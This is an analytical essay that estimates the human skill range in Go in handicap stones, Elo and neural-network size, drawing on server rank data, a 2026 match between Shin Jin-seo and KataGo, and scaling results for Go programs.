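About 40 stones separate a beginner from the best Go program, and 30 of them are below 1 dan. The table breaks this gap into steps. A stone here means one whole extra move, worth about 14 points, so H handicap stones make up for a gap of H − 0.5 stones.

| Step | Stones | Main evidence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
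| Beginner (30 kyu) to the median player on a large server (8 kyu) | 22 | Server ranks | Poor |
| 8 kyu to 1 dan | 8 | Server and tournament games | Good |
| 1 dan to 7 dan | 6 | European tournaments | Good |
| 7 dan to a 9-dan professional | 2–3 | Provisional European scale | Fair |
| 9-dan professional to Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player | 0.5–1 | Practice games against KataGo | Poor |
| Shin to KataGo | 1.5–2 | Practice games and a match in 2026 | Fair |
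| KataGo to perfect play | Perhaps 1–3 | Indirect arguments | Very poor |

### Beginners and amateurs

Nobody can directly test the gap between a beginner and a 1-dan player, because handicaps usually stop at nine stones and the 1-dan player would need to give about 30. The low ranks are instead based on chains of games between players who are closer in strength. The bottom of the scale is also partly a convention. The European Go Database moved it from 20 kyu to 30 kyu, which added ten stones to the official range.

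The best public data on amateur ranks comes from the Online Go Server (OGS). The forum post *Unofficial OGS rank histogram 2021* gives the rank at each percentile of the server's players.

| Percentile | Rank |
|---|---|
| 1st | 29.6 kyu |
| 10th | 19.4 kyu |
| 25th | 13.4 kyu |
| 50th | 8.2 kyu |
| 75th | 3.8 kyu |
| 92nd | 1.1 dan |
| 97th | 3.2 dan |
| 99th | 4.9 dan |

The middle half of these players spans fewer than 10 stones, but the distance from the 1st percentile to the 99th is 33.5 stones. The 1st percentile is 21 stones below the median, while the 99th is only 12 above it. The scale has no natural minimum, and the weakest account in the list is rated 68.4 kyu.

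These ranks are only useful here if one rank equals one handicap stone. The server's developers checked this in *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis*, using 9.08 million ranked games in which the handicap suited the players' ranks. If one rank equals one stone, Black should win about as often at every handicap. The developers compared Black's win rates with those in European tournaments and judged the match fairly good.

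Ranks can also drift over the years. *Quantifying OGS's rank deflation over time* estimates the strength of OGS players from their moves, using a KataGo network trained to imitate people of different ranks on KGS and other servers. Before the rating system changed in 2021, many OGS players ranked 10 kyu or below were much stronger than their rank suggested. The ranks then matched the KGS scale more closely until 2024, when the lower ones seem to have begun drifting again. The histogram uses the ranks introduced in 2021, when the match was closer, but the figure of 22 stones between a beginner and the median could easily be off by several stones.

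The median depends on who plays on each server. In the forum thread *Go Playing Population by Rating* (2015), Uberdude puts the KGS median at 5 kyu in 2010, three stones stronger than the OGS median in 2021. People who play often also seem to be stronger than the typical account holder. *Ranks histogram of ongoing live OGS games 2024*, which excludes games against programs and games played over days or weeks, finds that 4-kyu players make up about 7.7% of those playing at a given moment. According to the post, they may simply play more often than others.

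Most people who know the rules have no server rank. nazgand, who started the 2015 thread, estimated that nearly 18 million people in the world were better than 9 kyu. To get this figure, nazgand applied the share of ranked KGS players above that level, 22,965 of 31,063, to an estimated 24 million players. The result is surely far too high, because someone who plays a relative once a year is much less likely than someone who studies the game to have a KGS account or to be better than 9 kyu.

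Strong players are also rare among new accounts. Participants in *New players at OGS and how strong they are* point out that most dan players opened their accounts long ago or play elsewhere. Some think many people give up just below 1 dan because the last few kyu ranks take so much work. If so, a histogram shows both where people stop trying and where they reach their limit.

### From strong amateurs to professionals

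The European Go Database rates a 1-dan professional the same as a 7-dan amateur, at 2,700, and adds 30 points for each professional grade, up to 2,940 for 9 dan. At 100 points to a stone, each professional grade is worth 0.3 of a stone, so 1-dan and 9-dan professionals are 2.4 stones apart. The usual rule of thumb, a third of a stone per grade, gives a gap of 2.7 stones.

Amateurs and professionals overlap in strength. The database's examples include two leading European amateurs, Guo Juan and Lee Hyuk, whose ratings fall between those of 3-dan and 4-dan professionals. According to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*, a player becomes a professional by getting through an official qualifying system in Japan, Korea, China or Europe, so a strong player who never qualifies remains an amateur.

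Handicap games between amateurs and professionals would measure this step more directly, but nobody seems to have published enough results. The European figure therefore depends on professionals who play in European events, and the database's professional scale is labelled provisional.

A third of a stone per grade works best as an average over many players. It is a poor guide to the difference in strength between any two of them, since professionals normally keep their rank after their play declines. An ageing 9-dan may be weaker than a 1-dan who qualified last year. The scale also ends at 9 dan, so the best player in the world has the same rank as dozens of others.

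Many professionals have played handicap practice games against KataGo, which gives another way to compare them. Kim (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper article *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* that KataGo almost always won when it gave professionals two stones, that many could not hold out with three, and that some lost with four.

Shin did better. *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다”* (Ryu, 2026) quotes him as saying that until he agreed to play the 2026 match, he had never lost to such a program with three stones and never won with two. He seems to be about a stone stronger than many of his colleagues. The comparison is loose, since these practice games may have involved different versions of KataGo on different computers, and a single loss with four stones does not show that four was too few. But like the ratings, it suggests that professionals differ by a few stones at most.

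### The match in Seoul

In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He received two stones in each game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin chose this handicap because he thought that no human could win an even game and that three stones would favour him.

The time limits also helped Shin, who had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The program ran on four graphics cards of a type released in 2020, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it searched about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

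Few people expected Shin to win. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and that some analysts thought even six stones might be necessary. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) reports that Shin put his own chances at about 10%. According to Ryu's account of the press conference three days before the first game, Shin put them below 10% if a game turned into a fight, but at 60% to 70% or more if he could reach the endgame with some of his lead left. He was aiming for at least two wins. By then he had prepared against programs of similar strength, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* quotes him as saying he had begun to win more of these games with two stones.

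Shin lost the first game. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. He thought the program might have lost a point by playing it, but it also made a month of preparation useless. In the middle of the game, he tried to split two groups of white stones and lost the fight that followed. When he resigned after 245 moves, KataGo was 28.8 points ahead.

In the second game, Shin steered one corner into a very long sequence that professionals know by heart. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board. This left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin still had to win a fight in the centre, and he finished 4.5 points ahead. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and the broadcast's estimate of his winning chances never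 fell below 95%.

The margins give a rough measure of the gap. With two stones, Shin began each game about 18.5 points ahead by KataGo's estimate. The score therefore moved 47 points against him in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third, an average of 23 points, or 1.6 stones. The measure is rough because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to avoid trouble, and one who is losing takes risks that can make the loss larger.

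The next table compares the results with those expected for various gaps, assuming that the games are independent and that a stone is worth 200 Elo points, the lowest plausible value for top professionals.

| Handicap that would make the games even | Shin's chance in one game with two stones | Chance of winning at least two of three |
|---|---|---|
| Two stones | 50% | 50% |
| Three stones | 24% | 15% |
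| Four stones | 9% | 2% |
| Six stones | 1% | 0.03% |

Three games are too few to tell whether the right handicap is two stones or three, but they make six very unlikely under the conditions of this match. A higher value per stone would make six even less likely. The practice games support the same range. Shin's results put the even handicap between two and three stones before his preparation, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 stones, and probably close to two afterwards.

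Shin said that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo regularly with two stones. For a harder rematch, he suggested keeping the two stones but giving KataGo two or three points in return. NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* reports that he called this extremely difficult but not impossible. Three points are about a fifth of a stone, so Shin evidently thinks that he has only a small margin with two stones.

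The gap would be wider if KataGo had as much time as Shin, who used a little over three hours in the first game, or about 90 seconds a move. With 90 seconds instead of 20, KataGo could search about 4.5 times as many positions, or just over two doublings. At 200 Elo points per doubling, this would add at most 450 points. A stone is probably worth at least 400 points to a program at this level, so the extra time might be worth one stone, and probably less, because the gain from each doubling must shrink at some point.

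Shin had also prepared specifically for KataGo, giving up his normal style and avoiding fights wherever he could, while KataGo made no adjustment for him. Shin remarked that, unlike a human, it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A professional who gives an amateur a handicap often plays moves that would fail against the best reply, expecting the amateur to miss it. KataGo's search mostly assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it rarely sets such traps. A program that set them might be able to give Shin more than two stones without being any better at even games.

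Even with these allowances, the match result is hard to reconcile with the largest conversions from Elo to stones. John Fairbairn's calculation put AlphaGo Zero about nine stones above the best human in 2017. KataGo in 2026 is presumably at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, yet it did not beat Shin in a match where he had a two-stone handicap. The European formula puts AlphaGo Zero 2.2 stones ahead, which is much closer to the match result.

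### The distance to perfect play

Perfect play must be more than 1.5 to 2 stones above Shin, because KataGo does not play perfectly. Its newer networks still beat older ones, and specialised opponents can exploit its weaknesses.

The common estimate that perfect play is three stones above the top professionals now looks too low for many of them. Some have lost to KataGo with three or four handicap stones, and a perfect player should do at least as well. For Shin, three stones remains possible. NOWnews puts KataGo two to three stones above the AlphaGo of 2016. If perfect play is that far above KataGo, it would be four or five stones above Shin. However, each improvement leaves fewer points to gain, so the next one is likely to be smaller.

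The distance in stones from perfect play is also ambiguous. With no handicap and fair komi, a perfect player is one who never makes a move that worsens the result. But a player who gives three stones starts in a position where every move loses if the opponent replies perfectly, so the rules alone give no reason to prefer one move over another. The player could try to lose by as few points as possible and wait for mistakes, or look for moves that a human is likely to answer wrongly. The second approach should win with larger handicaps, but how large depends on the human's weaknesses. Three to five stones is therefore a reasonable guess for the distance between Shin and a perfect player who takes the first approach, but there is no good estimate for the second.

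### Whether professionals have improved since 2016

The best human players may have become stronger by learning from programs. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, said that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of such learning, The Korea Times reports. Shin credits his rise to first in the world to studying KataGo, according to NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？*.

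A rough calculation supports Park. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in 2016, and odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 241 Elo points, or about one stone between top professionals. If KataGo is two to three stones above that version of AlphaGo, it is three to four stones above the Lee of 2016. It is 1.5 to 2 stones above Shin, which would put Shin one to two stones above Lee. But nobody can play the 2016 AlphaGo against today's KataGo, and five games are too few to measure the gap between AlphaGo and Lee precisely. Lee was also 33 and past his best years, so any difference between him and Shin partly reflects the two players rather than their eras.

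Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured the change across the profession using 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals played between 2015 and 2019. They had a Go program estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. Before the first strong program became freely available in 2017, the average loss was 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards, it fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Professionals may not use programs during games, so any improvement had to come from what they had learned beforehand. Players made fewer large errors and played the program's first choice more often. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones, which would narrow the spread among professionals slightly.

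A fall of 30% probably amounts to much less than a stone. The study covers 749,190 moves, exactly 30 per game, while a full game usually has more than 200. The main figures therefore seem to describe the opening, where players can most easily copy a program.

tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, presses this objection against a similar study in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post. The study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by a different Shin and colleagues, compared professional games from 1950 to 2021 and found that decisions improved after strong programs appeared. But it considered only the first 60 moves, and earlier work by a related group had found no improvement after that point. In tuesdaybornwhale's experience, a tournament game requires no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60.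 The rest come from memory.

Shin and colleagues had considered this possibility. They reasoned that players who only remembered a program's moves would stop doing better once the game reached a position that no one had played before, but they found that the improvement continued. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale replies that this test suits chess better than Go, because Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time, and these can combine very early into a new whole-board position. In one of the blogger's own games, the position was new by move 7, but both players were still following sequences they knew at move 36.

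These studies' scoring also magnifies mistakes in the opening. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, White's estimated chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with 6.5, so one point of komi changes it by 16 percentage points. Late in a game that one side has nearly won, a one-point mistake barely changes the estimate.

These numbers can be used to convert the improvement that Choi and colleagues found into stones. If a player saves 0.76 percentage points on each of the 30 recorded moves, the total is about 23 percentage points. At tuesdaybornwhale's rate, that is 1.4 points on the board, or a tenth of a stone. The program they used may have reacted less sharply to a single point, which would make the gain somewhat larger, but it would have to be several times larger to reach half a stone.

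Professionals' openings have clearly improved. The gain matters in close games but is very small when measured in stones. The evidence for a larger gain comes from Shin, and it may apply only to him and a few others who have learned to use programs unusually well. The data of Choi and colleagues also end in 2019, before most of the progress Shin describes.

### What an ordinary person could reach

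The LessWrong estimate depends on the trained range, whose top is fairly well known. Labelle puts it at about 10 dan on the amateur scale, which fits the European professional ratings and Shin's results against KataGo and should be right to within about a stone. If the whole trained range is 10 stones, an unusually bad person who trains extensively must end up at about 1 kyu.

The commenter's assumption that the median person reaches a few amateur dan is demanding. On OGS in 2021, a 1-kyu player was stronger than nearly 90% of the other players. If "a few" means three, the commenter's median person would be stronger than about 97% of them.

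Most OGS players have not trained extensively, so these percentages do not refute the assumption. A participant in the discussion of the 2021 histogram lists what a strong player needs, including time, motivation, good teachers, strong opponents, many solved problems and an early start. Nearly everything on the list concerns practice. If everyone had these advantages, the lower tail of the histogram would mostly disappear. It is unknown how much of the remaining spread comes from aptitude.

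Professional trainees practise extensively, often from childhood, but they are a selected group because children who learn slowly are unlikely to begin such training or to stay in it. They therefore provide an upper limit. Those who qualify enter the profession at about 7 dan on the amateur scale, so the median person with the same training would presumably finish below that. Ordinary server players provide a weak lower limit. People who play as a hobby reach a median of 5 to 8 kyu, and several years of serious study should take most of them further, but a person picked at random may have less talent for the game than someone who chose to take it up.

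The median trained person could therefore plausibly end up anywhere from about 5 kyu to 5 dan. The commenter does not say whether the extensive training begins at age 5 or 35, and a late start would probably lower the result by several ranks.

In a simple model, skill after training follows a bell curve when measured in stones. If the best player is five standard deviations above the median (about one person in 3.5 million) and an unusually bad player is two below it (about one in 44), the gap between them is 1.4 times the distance from the median to the best.

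| Level of the median trained person | Stones from the median to the best player | Whole trained range in stones, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dan | 5 | 7 |
| 3 dan | 7 | 10 |
| 1 dan | 9 | 13 |
| 5 kyu | 14 | 20 |

With a median of 3 dan, the model gives 9.8 stones, close to the commenter's 10, so the two guesses are at least consistent. The result changes little, to 10.5 or 9.3 stones, if the best player is four or six standard deviations above the median instead of five. Lowering the median by one rank adds 1.4 stones.

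The bell curve is the more doubtful assumption. Stones become harder to gain near the top, which would compress the upper half of the distribution and leave a longer tail below. The OGS ranks have a lower tail about 1.8 times as long as the upper one. If the distribution of trained players had the same shape and a median of 3 dan, the range would be 12 stones. That is probably too high, because much of the lower tail on OGS consists of beginners, but the asymmetry is a reason to think that 10 stones is slightly low.

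The range of skill among trained people is most plausibly 10 to 13 stones, though anything from 7 to 20 is possible. To narrow this estimate, someone would have to teach Go to a large group of people chosen without regard to talent, keep them practising for years, and include everyone's results, even those who did badly.

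## The human range in Go expressed as a ratio of network sizes

The estimates of the separate factors now go into a single formula:

size ratio = 2^(stones × Elo per stone ÷ Elo per doubling).

If the human range is 10 stones and each stone is worth 100 Elo points, the range spans 1,000 points. At the Connect Four gain of 106 points per doubling, that is 1,000 ÷ 106, or 9.4, doublings, so the larger network has about 700 times as many parameters as the smaller one. If a stone is worth 200 points instead, the number of doublings is twice as large and the ratio rises to about 480,000. The next table gives the ratio for a 10-stone range at several values.

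| Elo per stone | 106 Elo per doubling | 200 Elo per doubling | 300 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 32 | 10 |
| 150 | 18,000 | 180 | 32 |
| 200 | 480,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The calculation gives the LessWrong comment's factor of 1,000 when doubling the network adds as much strength as one stone. Ratings among related networks tend to exaggerate the gain from a doubling, and noisy human ranks make a stone seem worth less than it is. Both of these known errors make the calculated ratio too low.

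### Adding up the stones

A stone is worth more Elo near the top of the range, so a single average is only a shortcut. Under the European formula, the gap between two players is

Elo gap = 2,800 × log10((3300 − lower rating) ÷ (3300 − higher rating)).

If the best human is at 10 dan, a 10-stone range starts at 1 kyu. The distance to 3,300 falls from 1,300 to 300 over those ten stones, which gives a gap of 1,783 Elo. The last three stones account for nearly half of that gap.

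The table below applies this to several ranges, all ending at the best human. The last four columns give the size ratio for different gains per doubling in network size. The gain estimated from KataGo's networks is about 200 points, and the 150-point column is included because the gain may be smaller at amateur level.

| Lower end of the range | Stones | Elo gap | 106 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
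| Strong amateur, 7 dan | 3 | 843 | 250 | 49 | 19 | 7 |
| Weak trained player, 3 dan | 7 | 1,464 | 14,000 | 870 | 160 | 29 |
| Weak trained player, 1 kyu | 10 | 1,783 | 120,000 | 3,800 | 480 | 62 |
| Weak trained player, 4 kyu | 13 | 2,036 | 600,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 110 |
| Weak trained player, 11 kyu | 20 | 2,477 | 11 million | 93,000 | 5,300 | 310 |
| Beginner, 30 kyu | 39 | 3,209 | 1.3 billion | 2.8 million | 68,000 | 1,700 |

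For the most plausible trained range, 10 to 13 stones, the columns for 150 and 200 points give ratios from 480 to 12,000. The commenter's 1,000 is towards the low end of that span. Across all four columns, the same two rows give ratios from 62 to 600,000, so the ratio is very uncertain.

The attained range is narrower here than at one doubling per stone, because the low kyu ranks are worth few Elo points each. At 200 points per doubling, the 29 stones between 30 kyu and 1 kyu multiply the ratio by only 140. The bottom row is only an illustration, because beginners are weak mostly from lack of practice.

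Ratings of professionals suggest the first row is too low. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts the top player's 2022 rating at 3,845 and a weak professional's at about 2,738. If a weak professional is about as strong as a 7-dan amateur, the gap is 1,107 Elo instead of 843, and at 200 points per doubling the ratio is 46 instead of 19.

### How well small networks play

A match between people and a network hundreds of times smaller than AlphaZero's would test the estimate. Nobody seems to have published such a match, or even a network that small with a known strength. Wu notes that AlphaZero's network was about the size of KataGo's 20-block b20c256. KataGo's 6-block b6c96 needs 24 times less arithmetic per position than b20c256, according to measurements in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Lionffen's b6c64 is about 53 times smaller than b20c256. Expressing the strength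 of these networks in human ranks requires comparing them with other programs.

A poster in the forum thread *What is the strength of KataGo?* recalled that a fairly modern KataGo network held 8 dan on the Go server KGS without search, using one visit per move. In another thread, *KataGo V1.3*, a user called Vargo tested a 20-block network with one playout per move against the commercial program Zen. It won 19 of 20 games against Zen's 4-dan setting and 2 of 10 against its 8-dan setting. Vargo guessed that the raw network was between those levels, which puts it at roughly 6 dan.

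At 1,200 visits, KataGo's rating for that 20-block network is 1,269. If b6c64 matches KataGo's old 10-block networks, it would be between −280 and 300 on the same scale. If the gap is equally wide without search, b6c64 would play at about 13 kyu to 4 kyu. If the gap is only half as wide without search, as it was between KataGo's 18-block and 28-block networks, b6c64 would play at 1 kyu to 2 dan. So without search, a network about one fiftieth of AlphaZero's size plays roughly like a weak trained human, or somewhat worse.

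With 1,200 visits, b6c64 plays much better. Comparison with Leela Zero puts the strongest 10-block network from g170 roughly at the edge of superhuman play. That network's rating of 300 on KataGo's scale is therefore about the level of the best human, and −280 is about 8 dan, which puts b6c64 among the professionals. According to KataGo's description, b6c64 cannot take in the whole board at once because it has only six blocks, so it may be oddly weak when very large groups are in danger or when two groups race to capture each other. A human opponent could aim for such positions.

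The forum thread *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (2018) links ratings to human ranks in a different way. A user named xela rated dozens of programs on a home computer and set GNU Go, an older free program, at 1,500, assuming it plays at about 5 kyu. KataGo's 6-block network, added later, finished 1,668 points above GNU Go in one-minute games and 1,720 above it in five-minute games. By the European formula, 1,700 points above 5 kyu is almost 9 dan. KataGo's own scale, tied to the best human in the same way as for b6c64, puts b6c96 at only 2 or 3 dan with 1,200 visits.

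| Network | Size compared with AlphaZero's | Search | Approximate human level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b20c256 | Same | One playout | 4 to 8 dan | 30 games against Zen |
| b10c128 | 1/8 | 512 playouts | Above Zen's 9-dan setting | Chain of four-game matches |
| b6c96 | 1/24 | 1,200 visits | 2 to 3 dan | KataGo and Leela Zero ratings |
| b6c96 | 1/24 | Five-minute games | Almost 9 dan | Ratings tied to GNU Go |
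| b6c64 | 1/53 | 1,200 visits | 8 to 10 dan | Comparison with 10-block networks |
| b6c64 | 1/53 | None | 13 kyu to 2 dan | Extrapolated from b20c256 |

The two values for b6c96 differ by about six stones, which is a fair estimate of the uncertainty in these conversions. The networks may come from different runs, and a time limit differs from a fixed number of visits. GNU Go's rating in the five-minute games was also very uncertain. Elo also predicts results between programs badly when particular openings matter. Wu (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, a mailing-list discussion about a server for Go programs, names the flying dagger, a long corner sequence, as the most noticeable case. A user in the *KataGo V1.3* thread found that a KataGo network led a Leela Zero network by 137 points in openings where the sequence can occur and by 296 in openings where it cannot, though from only 74 games.

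With search at 1,200 visits, a network 500 times smaller than AlphaZero's would have about 47,000 parameters. If it lost 200 points for every halving below b6c64, it would still play at 4 to 8 dan, much better than a weak trained human. At that rate, the network would have to shrink to roughly 900 to 7,000 parameters before it fell to 1 kyu. In KataGo's design, the first layer combines 18 features of each point over a 5-by-5 area, so even with eight channels that layer alone would use 3,600 parameters. Strength almost certainly falls faster than 200 points per halving before a network gets that small, which would make the true ratio across the human range lower than the formula gives with this much search.

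Without search, the sizes are more realistic. KataGo's 40-block network, with 47 million parameters, is an estimated 1,107 points below the best human when it plays alone. At 200 points per doubling, closing that gap would take about 46 times as many parameters, or 2.2 billion. AlphaGo Zero's raw 40-block network was only 545 points below the best human on DeepMind's scale, and closing that gap would take 6.6 times as many parameters, or about 310 million. Dividing these two totals by b6c64's 440,000 parameters gives a ratio between 700 and 5,000.

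This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the commenter's estimate, and it gives a similar answer. But it still uses the assumed gain per doubling for the top of the range, and the lower end could be anywhere from 13 kyu to 2 dan. Lionffen was also trained with newer methods than the large networks, which makes the ratio look higher than it is.

### One training run across the human range

AlphaGo Zero's training curve seems to give a very different result. Ryan Greenblatt read the curve by eye in a June 2025 post for Redwood Research, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* One version passed 2,400 Elo, about the level of the 1,000th best human, after 15 hours of training, and reached 4,000, somewhat above the best human, after 40. If the hardware stayed the same, training compute grew by a factor of only 40/15, or 2.7. Assuming there are 100,000 to a million Go players, Greenblatt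 equates the improvement with about 1.9 standard deviations of skill among them. That works out at close to 4 standard deviations for ten times the compute.

Computer Go as a field took far longer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that it took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, though that covers the whole range of skill humans have attained rather than the step from the 1,000th best player to the best.

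The curve is also much steeper than any scaling law for board games. A gain of 1,600 points from 2.7 times the compute comes to about 1,100 points per doubling. In Hex, ten times the compute adds about 500 points, so 1,600 points would require

10^(1,600 / 500) ≈ 1,600 times the compute.

At the Connect Four and Pentago rate of 220 points per tenfold increase, they would require nearly 20 million times as much. These figures are illustrations, since neither rate comes from Go, but they differ too much from 2.7 for the choice of game alone to explain the difference.

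Most of the difference comes from comparing two stages of one training run with programs trained separately for different lengths of time. AlphaGo Zero's network was the same size at hour 15 as at hour 40. At hour 15 it had barely begun to use its capacity, so it was weaker than 15 hours of computing could have made it. If a developer instead trained one program for 15 hours and another for 40, choosing the best network size and learning-rate schedule for each, the 15-hour program would have a smaller network, which plays more games in the available time, and its learning rate would fall as the 15 hours ran out. It should finish well above 2,400. On the Hex slope, the 40-hour program would lead it by only about 210 points.

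The scaling laws for compute describe separately optimised programs like these. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, large networks needed more play to reach the line of best agents. A large network's curve starts below that line and catches up with it, so it must rise more steeply than the line.

Greenblatt also warns that learning-rate cuts and a badly chosen network size can make progress within a run look misleadingly fast, and says he had no figures for separately optimised runs to use instead. The final AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach ratings of both 2,400 and 4,000. He takes this as some evidence that the choice of size makes a substantial difference. He also writes that progress around the human range was slower in practice than 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating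 human games, crossed the range substantially more slowly, but asks whether anyone can confirm this.

The curve is good evidence that a network with enough capacity can go from strong human to superhuman play in about a day of training. It can't show how much capacity each level requires, because the network was the same size at hour 15 and hour 40.

### Objections to the thousandfold estimate

The commenter meant the guess about a doubling to apply to networks near AlphaZero's level, where a stone is worth far more Elo than it is among amateurs. Dave de Vos estimated the value of a stone at that level from KataGo's evaluation of the empty board. With a komi of 7.5, KataGo gives Black a 44% chance of winning, which drops to 6.2% if Black passes on the first move. Passing makes Black's odds about 12 times worse, a loss of 430 Elo. lightvector (2020) adds in *Strength as error distribution*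 that this figure applies to KataGo's self-play games, where the search averages roughly 300 or 400 visits.

At 200 Elo per doubling, a doubling near AlphaZero's level is therefore worth about half a stone, so the commenter's guess of one stone is too high for the networks it was meant to describe. But the guess is about right for the range to which the commenter applied it, the ten stones below the best human. A stone there averages 178 Elo, so a doubling is worth 1.1 stones. If a doubling were worth a full stone near AlphaZero's level, or 430 Elo, and the same 430 Elo everywhere below, the ten stones would take only about four doublings, or an 18-fold increase in size. A gain of 430 Elo per doubling is unlikely, because KataGo's fair comparisons give at most 288.

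Developers also usually train their larger networks for longer, so some of the apparent gain from size can come from the extra training. KataGo's raw figure of 557 points per doubling includes that gain, and at that rate a 10-stone range would require a network only nine times as large. The estimate of 200 points per doubling avoids most of this error because it comes from networks trained on the same games.

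Better training can shrink the networks needed to match human players without changing the ratio between their sizes. Lionffen's b6c64 may match 10-block networks that have nearly seven times as many parameters. If the same improvement cut the size required for every level of play by a factor of seven, the ratio between the best player's network and the weak player's network would stay the same. The ratio changes only if training methods help small networks more than large ones, or the reverse. That is hard to rule out while the methods are still changing. In September 2026, KataGo's developers wrote that their new transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, so comparing them with a well-tuned small network would understate the value of size.

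Search can also hide the difference between a small network and a large one, so one can infer almost nothing about the size of a program's network from knowing only that it plays like a top professional. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a transformer-based program that searched 65,536 positions per move. Its estimated rating was 3,848, about that of the best human, and it won two of three games against strong professionals. KataGo's 40-block network passes the best human with about 128 playouts. The transformer program used 512 times as much search, or nine doublings, to reach about the same level. At 200 Elo per doubling, the extra search is worth 1,800 Elo, as much as the whole 10-stone range.

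Short time limits also hide some of a larger network's advantage, though less obviously. In xela's five-minute games, KataGo's 20-block network was 1,273 points stronger than its 6-block one, but in one-minute games its lead was only 602. Replying to xela's first results, Uberdude explained that a big network can suffer in fast games because it has time for fewer playouts. A program has to read a ladder, a chase that may cross the entire board, to the end. A 40-block network with only 200 playouts may not get that far, despite its better judgement, while a smaller network with 800 can.

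The rating curves in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggest that search adds the same amount to every network's rating. If so, giving every network the same number of visits solves the problem, because the amount of search changes which networks match the human range but not the ratio between the largest and the smallest. With 1,200 visits, very small networks would cover the range, while without search it would run from something like b6c64 to networks much larger than KataGo's 40-block one.

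The evidence for equal gains is inconsistent, though. KataGo's 18-block and 28-block networks were closer in strength without search, and AlphaGo's policy networks gained only about 115 Elo per doubling in size when they played without search. At that rate, covering the 10-stone range of 1,783 Elo would require a network about 46,000 times as large, rather than 480 times. Greenblatt likewise suspects that the returns to training compute in Go fall to around 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase without search during play. The commenter's factor of 1,000 is therefore easier to defend for programs that search than for networks that don't.

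## How wide the human range is in other games, jobs and physical tasks

A ten-stone difference in trained Go skill is about 1,780 Elo points under the European formula. Judging whether that is wide or narrow requires a comparison with other tasks. Most of those have no handicap stones, but three other measures can replace them.

Researchers who study games count the steps in skill between a beginner and the champion, where the player at each step beats the one below, say, 75% of the time. This method can compare Go with tennis or any other contest between two sides, but it needs a winner and a loser. For a typist or a bricklayer, one can divide the best person's output by the typical person's, but this requires a quantity with a true zero, which Elo ratings lack. The standard deviation, which measures how far the members of a group typically lie from its average, works for almost anything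 measurable. It shows how unusual the best person is within the group, but a gap of three standard deviations may decide every game in one activity and hardly matter in another.

### Steps from beginner to champion

Bill Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, counts the steps in skill from the best player in the world down to an absolute beginner, where each player beats the next one down three times out of four. He calls the number of steps a game's "complexity number" (*Comparing Games of Skill and Chance*, The Gammon Press, 2014). In chess, a gap of 200 rating points gives the stronger player about a 75% chance, and ratings run from about 2,800 to a theoretical low near zero, so Robertie gets 14 steps.

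*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a similar count, called depth, with steps of 60%.

| Game | Robertie (75% steps) | Cauwet and colleagues (nominally 60% steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Go, full board | 40 | At least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | At least 16 |
| Go, 9-by-9 board | Not listed | At least 14 |
| Shogi | Not listed | At least 11 |
| Scrabble | 10 | Not listed |
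| Draughts (checkers) | 8 | At least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | At least 4 |
| Poker | 8 | At least 1 |

The Independent printed another version of Robertie's list, in which poker has 10 steps, blackjack 2 and roulette none.

A 75% step is 191 Elo points wide and a 60% step is 70, so the two columns should differ by a factor of 2.7. Chess ratings from 0 to 2,800 span about 15 steps of 75% or 40 steps of 60%, so the 16 for chess in the right-hand column is almost certainly a count of 75% steps. The figure for small-board Go has the same problem. Cauwet and colleagues derive its depth of 14 from a range of 2,200 Elo between random play and the best program, but that range spans 31 steps of 60%.

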